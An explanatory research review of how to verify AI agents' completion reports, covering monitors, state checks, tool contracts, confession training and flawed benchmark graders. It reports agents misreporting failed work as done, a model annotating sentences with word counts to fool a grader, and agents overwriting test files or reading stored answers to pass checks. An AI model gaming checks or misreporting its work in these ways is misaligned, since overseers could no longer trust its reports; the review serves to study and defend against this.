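| Hook event | Possible use by a monitor |
|---|---|
| `SessionStart` | Take a snapshot of the project's files |
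| `UserPromptSubmit` | Update the postconditions when the user changes the request |
| `PreToolUse` | Copy any other record that the agent is about to change |
| `PermissionRequest` | Log that the agent asked for approval |
| `PostToolUse` | Note which files and records to check later |
| `Stop` | Compare the agent's final message with the state |

Kim and colleagues warn that hooks may not catch every tool call, so they rely on the copied transcript for the complete record. They use the `Stop` event only to save a final copy. To hold back a false report, the harness would have to wait at `Stop` for the monitor's verdict and pass any mismatch back to the agent. It would also have to limit how many times it does this, because an agent that keeps stopping without fixing the booking could otherwise loop forever.

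## Does checking state reduce false reports?

False successes were rare among Advani's telephone-company runs, where the customer could also check the system, but nobody had added that check to test its effect. Measuring the effect requires comparing runs that differ only in whether a check is available. Checking could help because an agent that sees the result writes fewer false reports, or because a gate stops them while the agent writes as many as before.

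### Changing only the tool's interface

Wang built AFT-Bench to measure the first effect. Each pair of runs uses the same task, starting data, fault and model, and differs only in the tool's interface. To test final reports, Wang made the tools return false responses, indicating either success when the requested change was missing or failure when it was already in place. The agent could get reliable evidence of the resulting state in only one run of each pair.

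Verification cut the share of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 pairs (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5). In a smaller test of 27 pairs, only part of a multi-part task took effect, and the tool's response overstated what was complete. Verification raised the share of correct final claims in that test by 51.9 points (interval 25.9 to 77.8).

The average hides large differences between the three models.

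| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol could use the evidence it received but did not benefit from it, because its reports were more cautious and already avoided these incorrect claims. This caution may be limited to tool responses, since other GPT-5.6 models often overstated how many files they had read in OverclaimBench.

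Wang planted the faults, so the results don't show how many false reports a company would avoid. If tools returned false responses in 1% of runs, cutting the false-report rate in those runs by 27.8 percentage points would prevent about three false reports per 1,000 runs overall.

### Why better reasoning can't settle a lost response

Wang extends his equation for timeouts by adding what the agent can safely do next. Let h be the history in which a payment that timed out went through and h′ the one in which it didn't. Γ(h) is what the agent sees, and A(h) is the set of next actions that are safe. Wang calls the interface ambiguous if

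Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅,

meaning that the two histories look the same but have no safe action in common. If the payment went through, the agent must not send it again. If it didn't, the agent has to send it to finish the task. Either choice is therefore wrong in one of the two cases, however capable the model.

The argument depends on the two sets having nothing in common. Calling a person or reporting the outcome as unknown is often safe in both cases, so a cautious model can avoid a false report without verifying anything, but it can't finish the job that way. When Wang interrupted operations partway through, agents recovered in all 72 pairs if the interface let them resume the operation and in none if it didn't, whichever model they used.

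An interface can remove the ambiguity by letting the agent look up the payment. It can also make one action safe in both histories, for example by ensuring that a repeated request has no further effect. Interfaces with the second kind of protection reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 points. When Wang repeated the safety tests with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the protected ones produced none.

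### Checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues combined both remedies in a wrapper, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It handles each call as follows:

1. Send the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a definite failure, return it to the agent.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait and then check the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition holds, return success without retrying. If the check is undecided, wait and check again. If the postcondition does not hold, send the call again with the same key.

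The key is a short code computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. It prevents duplicates as long as the service supports such keys and the wrapper does the retrying. If the language model instead issues a new call and rewords the message slightly, the key changes and no longer prevents the duplicate.

The wrapper was tested in a simulator on two tasks, the customer activation with its single welcome message and an invoice task in which the agent updates a row and creates a matching record. One model, Gemini Flash-Lite, attempted each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. The chance of a timeout was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium level and 35% at the high level, and other faults also became more common as the level rose.

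| Task | Faults | Success, without → with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without → with wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
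| Invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

Duplicates fell in all six settings. Only four of the six reductions have p-values below 0.05 in the paper's table, although its summary describes all six as significant. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking the state and to leave out idempotency keys. An agent without those instructions might have done better.

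The success rates also don't rule out duplicate actions. With the wrapper, all 25 high-fault runs of the customer task succeeded, although five contained a duplicate action. The success condition given for that task doesn't count welcome messages, so a run that sent a customer two could still count as a success.

A separate set of runs on the customer task tested which part of the wrapper helps.

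| Version | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did about as well as the full method, or slightly better. In each row the two rates add up to 100%, which suggests that here, unlike in the main experiment, any duplicate counted as a failure. That scoring would favour a version that never retries. The results support checking, but they provide little evidence on whether retrying afterwards is worth the risk.

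Mansoor and colleagues did not score the agents' completion reports, so the reduction in false reports has to be inferred. As written, the wrapper also accepts a clear success message without checking it, so it would accept the faulty booking tool's confirmation of the quiet room. To catch this error, the wrapper would have to check the postcondition after reported successes as well as after timeouts.

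### Checking what the tool returns

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks reported successes by examining the tool's response, not the environment. Each tool t has a contract {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must hold before the tool runs, and the postcondition Q must hold for the result before the system adds it to a store of trusted facts. If Q fails, the system discards the result and tries another tool.

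On MCP-Universe, a benchmark in which agents use real online services, the contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls.

| Stage | Reason for rejection | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Invented value, such as a file identifier | 8.4% |
| Before the call | Wrong format | 5.1% |
| Before the call | A required earlier step is missing | 4.1% |
| After the call | Empty result | 6.3% |
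| After the call | Result doesn't fit the request | 3.7% |
| After the call | Inconsistent state update | 1.8% |

Empty results matter most for false reports, because a service can return a success code with an empty response and an agent may mistake that for progress.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three MCP-Universe categories, compared with 51.5% for the best competing method. Removing the postconditions lowered the average to 46.2%, and removing the preconditions lowered it to 52.5%. Some of the differences come from very few tasks. In repository management, ToolGate led by two tasks out of 33.

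A contract on the response can't detect a false confirmation that is well formed, like the one from the faulty booking tool. It can also be too strict. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the weather in New York, and the system rejects a response that gives the temperature and conditions because it leaves out the humidity.

### A gate on a live data service

The closest thing to a field trial is an experiment by Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. Seven models worked on a live deployment of Onedata, a service that combines storage at independent sites. They had to copy a file to a named site, or delete a file everywhere, and confirm the result. A program outside the agent's session checked the state every three seconds until a 30-second deadline.

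Without a gate or an added fault, 23 of 56 copies missed the deadline, and agents reported 21 of these as complete. Some models had given a site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the request but copied nothing.

In 20 of the 21 cases, the agent had checked the state before reporting. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five times it took the transfer job's acceptance as proof that the file had arrived, and four times it read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. In the other five cases, the file arrived too late. An agent that can check the state may therefore still misread or ignore it.

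*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) describes a stricter procedure in which agents that make engineering drawings must measure the result before claiming to be done. With this procedure, silent failures fell from 22 to 5 in 156 attempts. The agents also made fewer claims, 126 instead of 153, and the share that were correct rose from 64.1% to 96.0%.

Orzechowski and colleagues instead took the decision away from the agent. Their gate released a report only after the outside program had detected the required state. If the agent had used the wrong target, the system gave it the right one and let it try again. If the transfer was slow, the system waited. All 56 task copies without an added fault ended in a verified report, although 29 had failed on the first attempt. In the 56 copies with an added delay of 35 seconds, every first attempt missed its deadline, but 53 were verified later. The other three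 ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified.

Later readings contradicted none of the 109 released reports, nor any of 50 reports about deletions. This is partly due to the design, since the gate waits until the condition holds and the later readings test the same condition. For copies, the condition is the file's size, so a file of the right size with damaged contents would pass both checks.

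The table also compares weaker checks on the ungated runs, showing how far each one's results differ from the polled state.

| Basis for accepting a report | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from calls or service health | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A language model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
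| One reading of the state at report time | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The language model avoided false acceptances by accepting very little, and it accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. A different transcript check, in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), did better on customer-service tasks. A model read only the last eight messages of each run, for less than a cent per run, and rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. But the check ran after the agent had finished, when a mistaken refund might already have gone out.

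Telling agents exactly what to check helped them do the work, but did less to stop them from reporting failures as complete. In a separate comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues gave agents the condition and the deadline and told them to keep checking. Missed deadlines fell from 23 of 56 to 8 of 56, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete. The gate added 5–17% to the cost of the two models for which they measured it.

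The feedback a monitor gives the agent after a failure also matters. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), when coding agents were told only that verification had failed, they repaired between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. The paper recommends telling the agent what is wrong rather than giving it more attempts.

### Training models to admit failure

Another approach is to train the model to report more honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore admit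 it in the confession without losing any reward it got by cheating, and the admission itself is rewarded.

In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences to fool the grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that learns to fool the grader of its answers may not learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Suppose an honest solution to a hard task has a 10% chance of earning the reward and a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. But admitting the trick is easy, and the model can point to the evidence. If an honest confession convinces its grader more than half the time, and a false one only half the time, training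 favours honest confessions. When OpenAI trained a model with a weak grader for both outputs, the model got better at fooling it with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the unconfessed violations involved real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

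A state check has an advantage over a confession when the agent is confused. An agent that believes the booking tool's false confirmation won't confess, because it doesn't know the booking failed, but a state check can show that the booking is missing. However, a state check can't detect shortcuts that don't change the environment.

| Situation | State check | Confession |
|---|---|---|
| The tool confirms an update it didn't save | Detects it | Misses it, if the agent believed the tool |
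| The agent misreads an error as success | Detects it | Probably misses it |
| The agent reports an update it knows it never attempted | Detects it, if the update is missing | Can reveal it |
| The agent reads 60 of 100 files and claims to have read all | Misses it | Can reveal it |
| The agent guesses after a timeout and happens to be right | Counts the report as true | Can reveal the guess |

Confessions could also help a monitor choose what to examine, since they list what the model was unsure about. But Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly answer the questions it was asked and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

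A later variant, *Split Personality Training* (2026), puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't make the model worse at its tasks, the way training confessions into the model's main weights might.

How often a model admits failure may depend largely on chance if training doesn't directly reward it for doing so. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In one test, ten training runs continued from the same midpoint and differed only in later random sampling. They ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

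These models were small, and confession training may give more stable results because it rewards honesty directly. Even so, if a new version solves as many tasks as the last one, a developer can't assume that it admits failures as often. Feng and colleagues also inserted a message saying that a verifier had found the answer wrong, but this made admissions no more consistent than inserting a paragraph break did. A monitor that finds a claim false should therefore correct or withhold the message rather than rely on the agent to report the problem.

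### Faults that nobody planted

Most of these experiments tested checks against faults the researchers had chosen. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), for example, systems without a verifier returned silent failures 13.2–17.6% of the time with planted wrong outputs, and the system with a verifier returned none.

Ordinary errors can be much harder to catch. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) evaluated Leni, his company's commercial business-analysis agent, on 400 public spreadsheet tasks. After the agent edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates the formulas, and a small model compares the values with the instruction. This check ran on 397 tasks, caught 8 of 40 wrong results, and raised no false alarms. The agent repaired 6 of the 8. The check probably missed so many because it had no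 written postcondition, so a model had to judge whether the numbers fitted the request. When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparison, the agent repaired 2 tasks instead of 6, though in a single run.

Dastidar gives a formula for when a check is worth having. If a step is correct with probability p, checking changes that to

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where c is the chance of catching an error, r the chance of repairing it, f the chance of a false alarm, and b the chance that a false alarm leads to damage. For Leni, about 10% of results were wrong, so the gain was 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points.

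The same formula shows how a check can do harm. Suppose 99% of payments go through, but the monitor reads an outdated copy and wrongly reports 2% of those as missing. If the agent pays again each time, 10,000 payments produce 198 duplicates, while retrying could fix at most 100 failed payments. An idempotency key that the payment service enforces brings b close to zero and makes the check useful again.

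In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the only verification approach shown to have been deployed in production. But deploying a monitor does not measure its effect, and none of the experiments described here counted false reports in customers' own work. Leni ran in its production configuration but on benchmark tasks, and Orzechowski and colleagues tested their live service on tasks they supplied themselves.

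The strongest results also come from checks written in advance for a few tasks. Mansoor and colleagues wrote conditions for two tasks, and so did Orzechowski and colleagues. In a small additional test, a fixed prompt recovered the correct condition, target and deadline from all 112 of Orzechowski and colleagues' task descriptions, but every description followed one of two templates.

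## Why is it hard to state what "done" means?

If a postcondition is wrong, a monitor that tests it correctly still gives the wrong verdict. Even the quiet-room request, a very simple office task, takes at least five conditions to describe.

### Preconditions, postconditions and oracles

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed describing a program by what must hold before and after it runs. In today's notation this is

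{P} C {Q},

which is the form of ToolGate's contracts, with a program C in place of the tool between the precondition and the postcondition.

The notation doesn't guarantee that Q describes what anyone wants. If a program is meant to sort a list of names and Q is "the output is in alphabetical order," a program that always returns an empty list satisfies Q. To rule that out, Q must also include the condition that the output contains the same names as the input.

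The precondition matters just as much for agents. "The quiet-room request is in the booking" is a sensible postcondition only if the traveller has a booking that the hotel can still change. If he has cancelled it, the agent should leave the database unchanged and explain why, so that case needs its own postcondition.

In software testing, a test oracle is any way of deciding whether a result is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. A 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues sorts oracles by origin. Some come from a written specification, and others from evidence such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Checking for crashes requires neither, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. When no oracle exists, a person has to judge whether the result is correct.

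An agent that leaves the list empty doesn't crash, and there is no earlier version of this traveller's request to compare with. A benchmark's designers can spend hours building the oracle for one task, but a deployed monitor needs a new one for every request.

### Five versions of one condition

Each row of the table adds a requirement to the quiet-room condition and keeps all those above it. The example is the booking of Marcus Reid, the traveller in the run that Li and colleagues print.

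| Version | Added requirement | A wrong outcome that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The booking contains a special request | The agent entered "high floor", another preference in Reid's profile |
| 2 | The request is for a quiet room | The ticket is still open, so a clerk handles the request again |
| 3 | The ticket is solved | The agent also moved the check-in date |
| 4 | Nothing else changed | The agent told Reid that the hotel guarantees a quiet room |
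| 5 | The agent told Reid that the hotel can't guarantee it | The agent never checked that it was talking to Reid |

Version 3 could also miss a less obvious error. In the printed run, the agent sent the booking tool a complete list of special requests with one entry, "quiet room". Reid had no earlier requests, so this did no harm. But if the tool replaces the old list and Reid had already asked for a cot, the same call would delete the cot request.

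Let G be the set of good outcomes and A the set that a condition accepts. The condition can make two kinds of error:

- A \ G, the bad outcomes it accepts.
- G \ A, the good outcomes it rejects.

Adding a requirement can only shrink A. It may remove bad outcomes, but it may also remove good ones, so a stricter condition isn't always better.

Version 4, taken literally, would reject Reid's successful run, because the agent also rewrote parts of the ticket and the booking system updated the booking's history. Version 5 can also be too strict. Before Reid gave his booking reference, the agent told him that quiet rooms were not guaranteed. A check that read only the closing message would reject an agent that said this at the start and didn't repeat it.

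The wording in version 2 is also hard to test. An exact match rejects harmless variations, and a search for "quiet room" accepts "quiet room no longer needed". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this negation problem in a checklist for benchmark designers.

All five versions describe records and messages, but Reid wants a quiet night. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, applies an older theory of software requirements to this gap. Its central formula is

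S, K ⊢ R,

where S is what the machine does, K is knowledge about the world, R is the required result, and ⊢ means that R follows from the other two. Sending a control signal to an elevator belongs to S, and the elevator's safe arrival at the right floor is R. For Reid, S is the entry in the booking, and K includes the assumption that reception staff read the list when they assign rooms. If they don't, all five versions can pass and he still gets the room next to the ice machine. The monitor can't test R before he arrives, but the hotel can test K by comparing last month's requests with the rooms it assigned.

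### Stating what must not change

"Nothing else changed" is hard to state precisely. Artificial intelligence researchers have called this the frame problem since 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it. A description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and most actions leave almost everything unchanged. ThinkingBox's small hotel world has 10 tools that change records and 98 database rows, so even one statement for each combination of tool and row would require 980 statements.

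The usual solution is to compare whole states. If W is the set of fields that the task may change, and S and S′ are the states before and after, the condition is

S′(x) = S(x) for every field x outside W.

This one line covers every row, and ThinkingBox's hash comparison works on the same principle. But someone still has to choose W, and Reid's run shows that W must include the booking's history and the ticket's tags.

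Documentation rarely helps in deciding what should stay the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues derived conditions for benchmark tools from the tools' descriptions. For a tool that adds data to a mobile phone plan, they had to make up both conditions about what should stay the same, because no text stated them. For a tool that cancels a flight reservation, the language they designed couldn't express "no other reservation is modified", so they settled for a weaker statement about an unrelated part of the database.

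Comparing whole states is also harder when a task has several acceptable results. If a customer asks for any morning flight and three are available, there are three correct final databases. If each flight also has two acceptable seats, there are six. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the reference include every state a successful agent could reach. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding tasks with more than one correct end state.

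Another option is to loosen the comparison. *IBLTs Measure Before They Decode* (2026), a paper on checking that databases agree, lists looser rules that operators ask for, such as ignoring milliseconds, trimming spaces or treating a missing value as empty text. Each rule makes the comparison miss some real differences by design. For the flight, it seems better to test properties, such as whether the customer has exactly one new reservation and whether it departs before noon, and to compare everything else exactly.

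### How often are benchmark checks wrong?

Benchmark designers have more time to define "done" than any monitor's operator does, so their mistakes give some idea of how hard it is. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judge outcomes.

| Benchmark | Fault in the check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | Accepts an unchanged database when the task is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
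| SWE-Lancer | Lets the agent overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Varies the numbers in the test data but not their arrangement | Overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Looks for page elements that websites have since changed | Understates one agent's score by 28 points |

The tau-bench case matters most for completion reports. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty messages passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at least seven of 14 models scored below 38% on the airline tasks, including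 GPT-5 at 30%. These models were still more useful than the agent that does nothing, which can't complete any task where the rules allow the customer's request.

"Nothing changed" is therefore a poor postcondition on its own. When the agent should refuse a request, the postcondition must also require that the agent looked up the ticket and explained the rule to the customer.

A sound condition can still give the wrong answer if the tool the agent uses is faulty. Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools in four benchmarks that change records or are described as doing so. For each tool they wrote a contract, most of whose clauses quote the documentation. For three of the benchmarks, a program then took a snapshot, called the tool and compared the result with the contract. They confirmed seven defects in the tools and one in a grader. They then extended the audit to all 25 such tools in one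 benchmark, AgentDojo, and found that at least 5 didn't work as documented.

One of these defects is in tau2-bench's mobile data tool. Its documentation says that the phone line must be active, but the code that enforces this is switched off. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 1,120 reference solutions and added two steps, suspending the line before the data purchase and resuming it afterwards. The benchmark gave all 1,120 runs full marks. They then repaired the tool so that it refused to add data to a suspended line, and the benchmark failed every run because its check looks for the added data at the end. The researchers built these runs by hand, and none of the unmodified reference solutions they replayed triggered the fault, so the result shows that the fault can occur but not that agents often trigger it.

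In MedAgentBench, the tool confirms writes to patient records without making them. Published success rates on the tasks that require an action go up to 71.33%, although no patient's record changed in any of those tasks.

When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in real tools, the audit program missed 33 that they had expected it to catch. In 29 of these cases, a clause covered the fault, but no test call exposed it. A monitor has less of this problem because it only has to judge the run it is monitoring, not every run the tool might produce.

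### A correct result reached the wrong way

The failure in the last row of the quiet-room table, where the agent never checks who it is talking to, differs from the others because the final records and the closing message can be identical whether or not the agent asked for identification. A condition based only on the records and message can't distinguish the two runs, however carefully someone words it.

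Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success and measured how common it is. Three models attempted tau-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 then judged every run against the policy and the task's correct solution. A run counted as clean only if it passed the benchmark and the agent also

- followed the policy,
- described the policy correctly,
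- did what it said it had done,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: passed the benchmark | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: passed and clean | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline: passed the benchmark | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: passed and clean | 44% | 30% | 9% |

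Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore involved at least one violation. The additional requirements also changed the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by the benchmark's measure but lost to it when only successes without violations were counted.

These figures are open to doubt because a language model, GPT-5, produced them, and it judged its own runs as well as other models'. Cao and colleagues therefore read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Their check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The measure is also strict, because misdescribing one rule disqualifies a run just as issuing a forbidden refund does. Misstatements of policy or data accounted for 35% to 65% of the violations in the airline runs, depending on the model.

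Some of these runs contain false completion reports. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something, got their confirmation and never made the tool call. The benchmark passes such a run if the correct solution didn't need that action. Advani counted false successes only among failed runs, so the study's figure of 6% of all runs excludes these cases. In a few conversations, the agent wasn't to blame, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to act.

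To detect violations of procedure, a monitor needs conditions on the trace as well as the state, such as a rule that approval must come before a deletion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses tau2-bench's labels for tools that write data, which let a program find each point where the agent commits a change and apply the policy there. This works only where the policy is written down. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect breaches of norms that experts follow but have never recorded.

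### Can models write the postconditions?

If every request needs its own condition, a language model will probably have to write most of them. In an early test, nl2postcond (2024), Endres and colleagues asked models to turn descriptions of small Python functions into postconditions. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) describes the conditions in such work as partial. For instance, a condition might require that a result isn't missing or that a number lies within a range. Like version 1 of the quiet-room condition, these are true of every good outcome and of many bad ones.

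*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) measures both kinds of error on 420 functions from 121 real software projects. A set of postconditions is correct if the original function never violates it in the project's tests. To measure completeness, Zhang and Zhai made about 20 to 30 mutants of each function, which are faulty copies with, for example, a changed comparison or returned value. A set is complete if it is correct and every mutant violates it.

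| Model | Correct | Complete | Correct within five attempts | Complete within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |

Both models more often wrote conditions that accepted the right program than conditions that also rejected the wrong ones. In a sample of the incomplete sets, 78% constrained the function's result too loosely, often when the result was a number or a short text. Another 16% left out part of the stored state.

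In 54% of a sample of incorrect sets, the model misused the specification language. A short guide to the language raised Claude's share of correct sets to 81.4%, but completeness rose only to 28.3%, so the guide did much less to help the model decide what to require. In another 34% of the sample, the model required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported, and a monitor with such a condition would reject good work.

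An agent's task usually comes as a request, with no code to read. Zhang and Zhai also tested the models with only a description in words, and the gap between correct and complete was widest there. But "the list contains a quiet-room request" is a simpler condition than most functions need.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Better methods also help. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise its conditions over several rounds of feedback and reports gains in both accuracy and completeness. *Breaking the Myth* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained specifically for this task, matched or outperformed much larger ones, including GPT-4o, on a collection of real Java bugs. Using a model that small would make it practical to write a condition for every request.

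The mutant method also applies to agents. Before using a quiet-room condition, a developer can make copies of a correct final record and damage each one differently, by emptying the list, reopening the ticket, moving the date or adding the request to another booking. The condition should reject every damaged copy but accept harmless variations, such as a different phrasing of the request.

This doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the request. A model that reads "somewhere quiet" as a request for a high floor may do the wrong task and then write a condition that confirms it. Having a different model write the condition reduces the risk. So does showing the traveller one plain sentence before the agent starts, such as "I'll ask the hotel for a quiet room and change nothing else."

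### Work without a clear end state

Much of the work people give to agents has no postcondition that a program could test. For example, a literature review has to cover what matters, and a complaint letter has to be firm without being rude. An agent told to "prepare for a business trip" can't know in advance what the traveller will accept. Park argues that nobody can fully specify such tasks beforehand, so the system has to fill in the details from company policy and other knowledge when the request arrives. Park also points out that people, unlike software, can refuse a command. An itinerary is final only once the traveller approves it, so the postcondition has to include that approval.

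Other results appear long after the agent has stopped. If an agent offers a discount to keep a customer from leaving, the database shows the discount immediately, but nobody knows for months whether the customer stayed, or whether the discount was the reason. A monitor can confirm "I applied the discount" the same day, but it should leave "I kept the customer" undecided and schedule a later check.

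Where no full condition for "done" exists, a monitor can still test necessary ones. For a literature review, it can check that the file exists, that every cited paper is real and that each quotation appears in its source. If the review fails any of these tests, it is not done, and the monitor can judge the agent's completion report false. A bad review can still pass them all, so passing leaves the verdict undecided. A system that reports a passing review as "verified" overstates what it has checked, just as an agent can overstate its work.

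Claims about process are often easier to check than claims about quality. People can disagree about whether a review is thorough, but if the agent says "I read all 40 papers", the transcript can show that it didn't. Cao and colleagues require the agent to report data accurately, which can also be checked without a defined end state, by comparing each statement with what the agent retrieved.

People have to check the rest by reading a sample. If 2% of an agent's reviews are seriously flawed, a person who reads 50 chosen at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. If 100 random reviews are all sound, the operator can be roughly 95% confident that the rate of seriously flawed reviews is below 3%. Sampling measures how reliable the agent is overall, but it doesn't show whether any particular unread review is sound.

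### When agents optimise for the check

A condition that works well on ordinary runs may stop working once agents have a reason to satisfy it. This can happen without any training, just by letting an agent try again until it passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and a the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If the check accepts every correct attempt and the attempts are independent, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

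(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a).

With a = 10%, about 9% of the results eventually accepted are wrong for a task the agent gets right half the time, and 47% are wrong for a task it gets right one time in ten. If the agent attempted the harder task only once, 9 runs in 100 would be both wrong and accepted. A monitor that returns failed tasks to the agent causes repeated attempts, so even a fairly good check can leave nearly half of the accepted results wrong.

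Specific feedback can raise p by improving the second attempt, but it can also show the agent a shortcut. For example, an agent told "ticket status: expected solved, found open" can change the status without resolving the issue.

Choosing between agents by their scores has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that weak tests had misordered 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard for coding agents. A company that picked the retail agent with the higher tau-bench score would have chosen Mistral-Large-3 over Kimi-K2-Thinking and got fewer clean runs.

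Training applies the same pressure over many more attempts. Li and colleagues trained several models with ThinkingBox's checks as the reward, and the pass rate of Qwen3.8-27B rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Training with careful state checks can improve how much of the work an agent does. But since most of these checks ignore the final message, a false report usually gets the same reward as a true one. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models' reports became more or less accurate.

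Training can teach a model to exploit a weak check. In OpenAI's work on confessions, a model trained against a weak grader got better at fooling it with its answers. State checks are harder to fool with words than a grader that reads prose, but agents can sometimes read or change parts of the check itself. KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where agents could read them. SWE-Lancer kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace them without the password.

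A common reply is that developers can keep some checks secret or vary them. In the example above, adding a second check that also accepts 10% of wrong results, but errs independently of the first, would reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong from 47% to about 8%. If both checks accept the same wrong results, the share stays at 47%. A second check that reads the same field from the same copy of the database therefore adds little. Reading a different record, or looking for unwanted changes instead of the expected one, should add more.

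Some evidence suggests that varied checks find errors that fixed checks miss. Researchers found the 31-point error in KernelBench by varying conditions that the original tests had held constant. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, one check accepted an attack if a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the command had run. Correcting that check removed an overestimate of 32.5%. These corrections came after the agents had finished, so they don't show whether agents trained against varied checks would behave better.

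An agent can also learn to exploit a check whose code is hidden. ThinkingBox's agents never see the assertions, but their rewards depend on whether the assertions pass, and over thousands of attempts that can be enough for training to find a weakness. A check is withheld only if it also stays out of the reward, the choice of model and the feedback to the agent. But a deployed monitor has to give the agent feedback on what to fix. An operator can partly resolve this conflict by reporting mismatches on the main conditions and keeping a few others for audits, replacing those few once the agent's developers have used the results to make changes.
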